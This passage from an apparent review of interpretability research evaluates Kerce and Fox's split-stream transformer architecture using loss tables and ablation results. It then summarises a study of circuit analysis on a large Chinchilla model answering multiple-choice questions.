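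Kerce and Fox also restrict how heads mix. In the setting they recommend, the attention layer's value and output matrices contain one number for each pair of heads. With six heads, each matrix has 36 numbers, compared with about 266,000 in an ordinary matrix of the same width. They tested this on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, trained on school materials.

| Mixing between heads | Validation loss | Reported increase |
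|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| One number per pair of heads, in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or MLP layers | 2.62 | 7.9% |

These percentages understate the harm to performance in two ways. First, the baseline already has two streams, and in a separate comparison the split itself raised the loss by about 3%, so the split and the recommended mixing together might raise it by around 6%. Second, loss is logarithmic. If these losses are in nats, a rise from 2.42 to 2.62 means the model gives the correct token about 18% less probability. Freezing the token stream did not raise the loss further, which was 2.66 with the stream frozen and 2.67 when attention could update it. That fits the weak effect of virtual heads in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, though these models are also small.

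Kerce and Fox checked that the streams do different work by deleting each one after training. Loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. They also multiplied all attention scores by up to 16, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. Loss rose by between 16% and 27%, and they take the fact that the models still worked as evidence for discrete algorithms. This evidence is weak, because sharpening attention raised loss more than deleting the whole context stream did. The tests measure how much the models rely on each stream and on spreading attention across tokens, but they don't measure how much of the models' behaviour anyone can explain. The architecture makes routes through the model easier to follow, but someone still has to find out what the heads and neurons on those routes compute.

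### Component-level analysis of a large model

Researchers can also apply the small-model methods unchanged to a large model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to study how a Chinchilla model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 small gives the letter of the right answer to multiple-choice questions.

Direct logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all worked at this size. The researchers identified a small set of heads and MLP layers that affect the answer directly. Some heads attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct answer and raise its logit, much as name movers do with "Mary". For ordinary questions, the researchers could compress these heads' queries, keys and values into far fewer dimensions without losing performance. The queries and keys seemed to represent an item's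 place in a list, such as "second".

This account held only partly when they replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters, so the heads must also use other information. The study left open how the model determines which answer is right. Finding the important components had scaled better than interpreting their activations. Three years later, Luger and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they could not determine the general function of the multiple-choice head.
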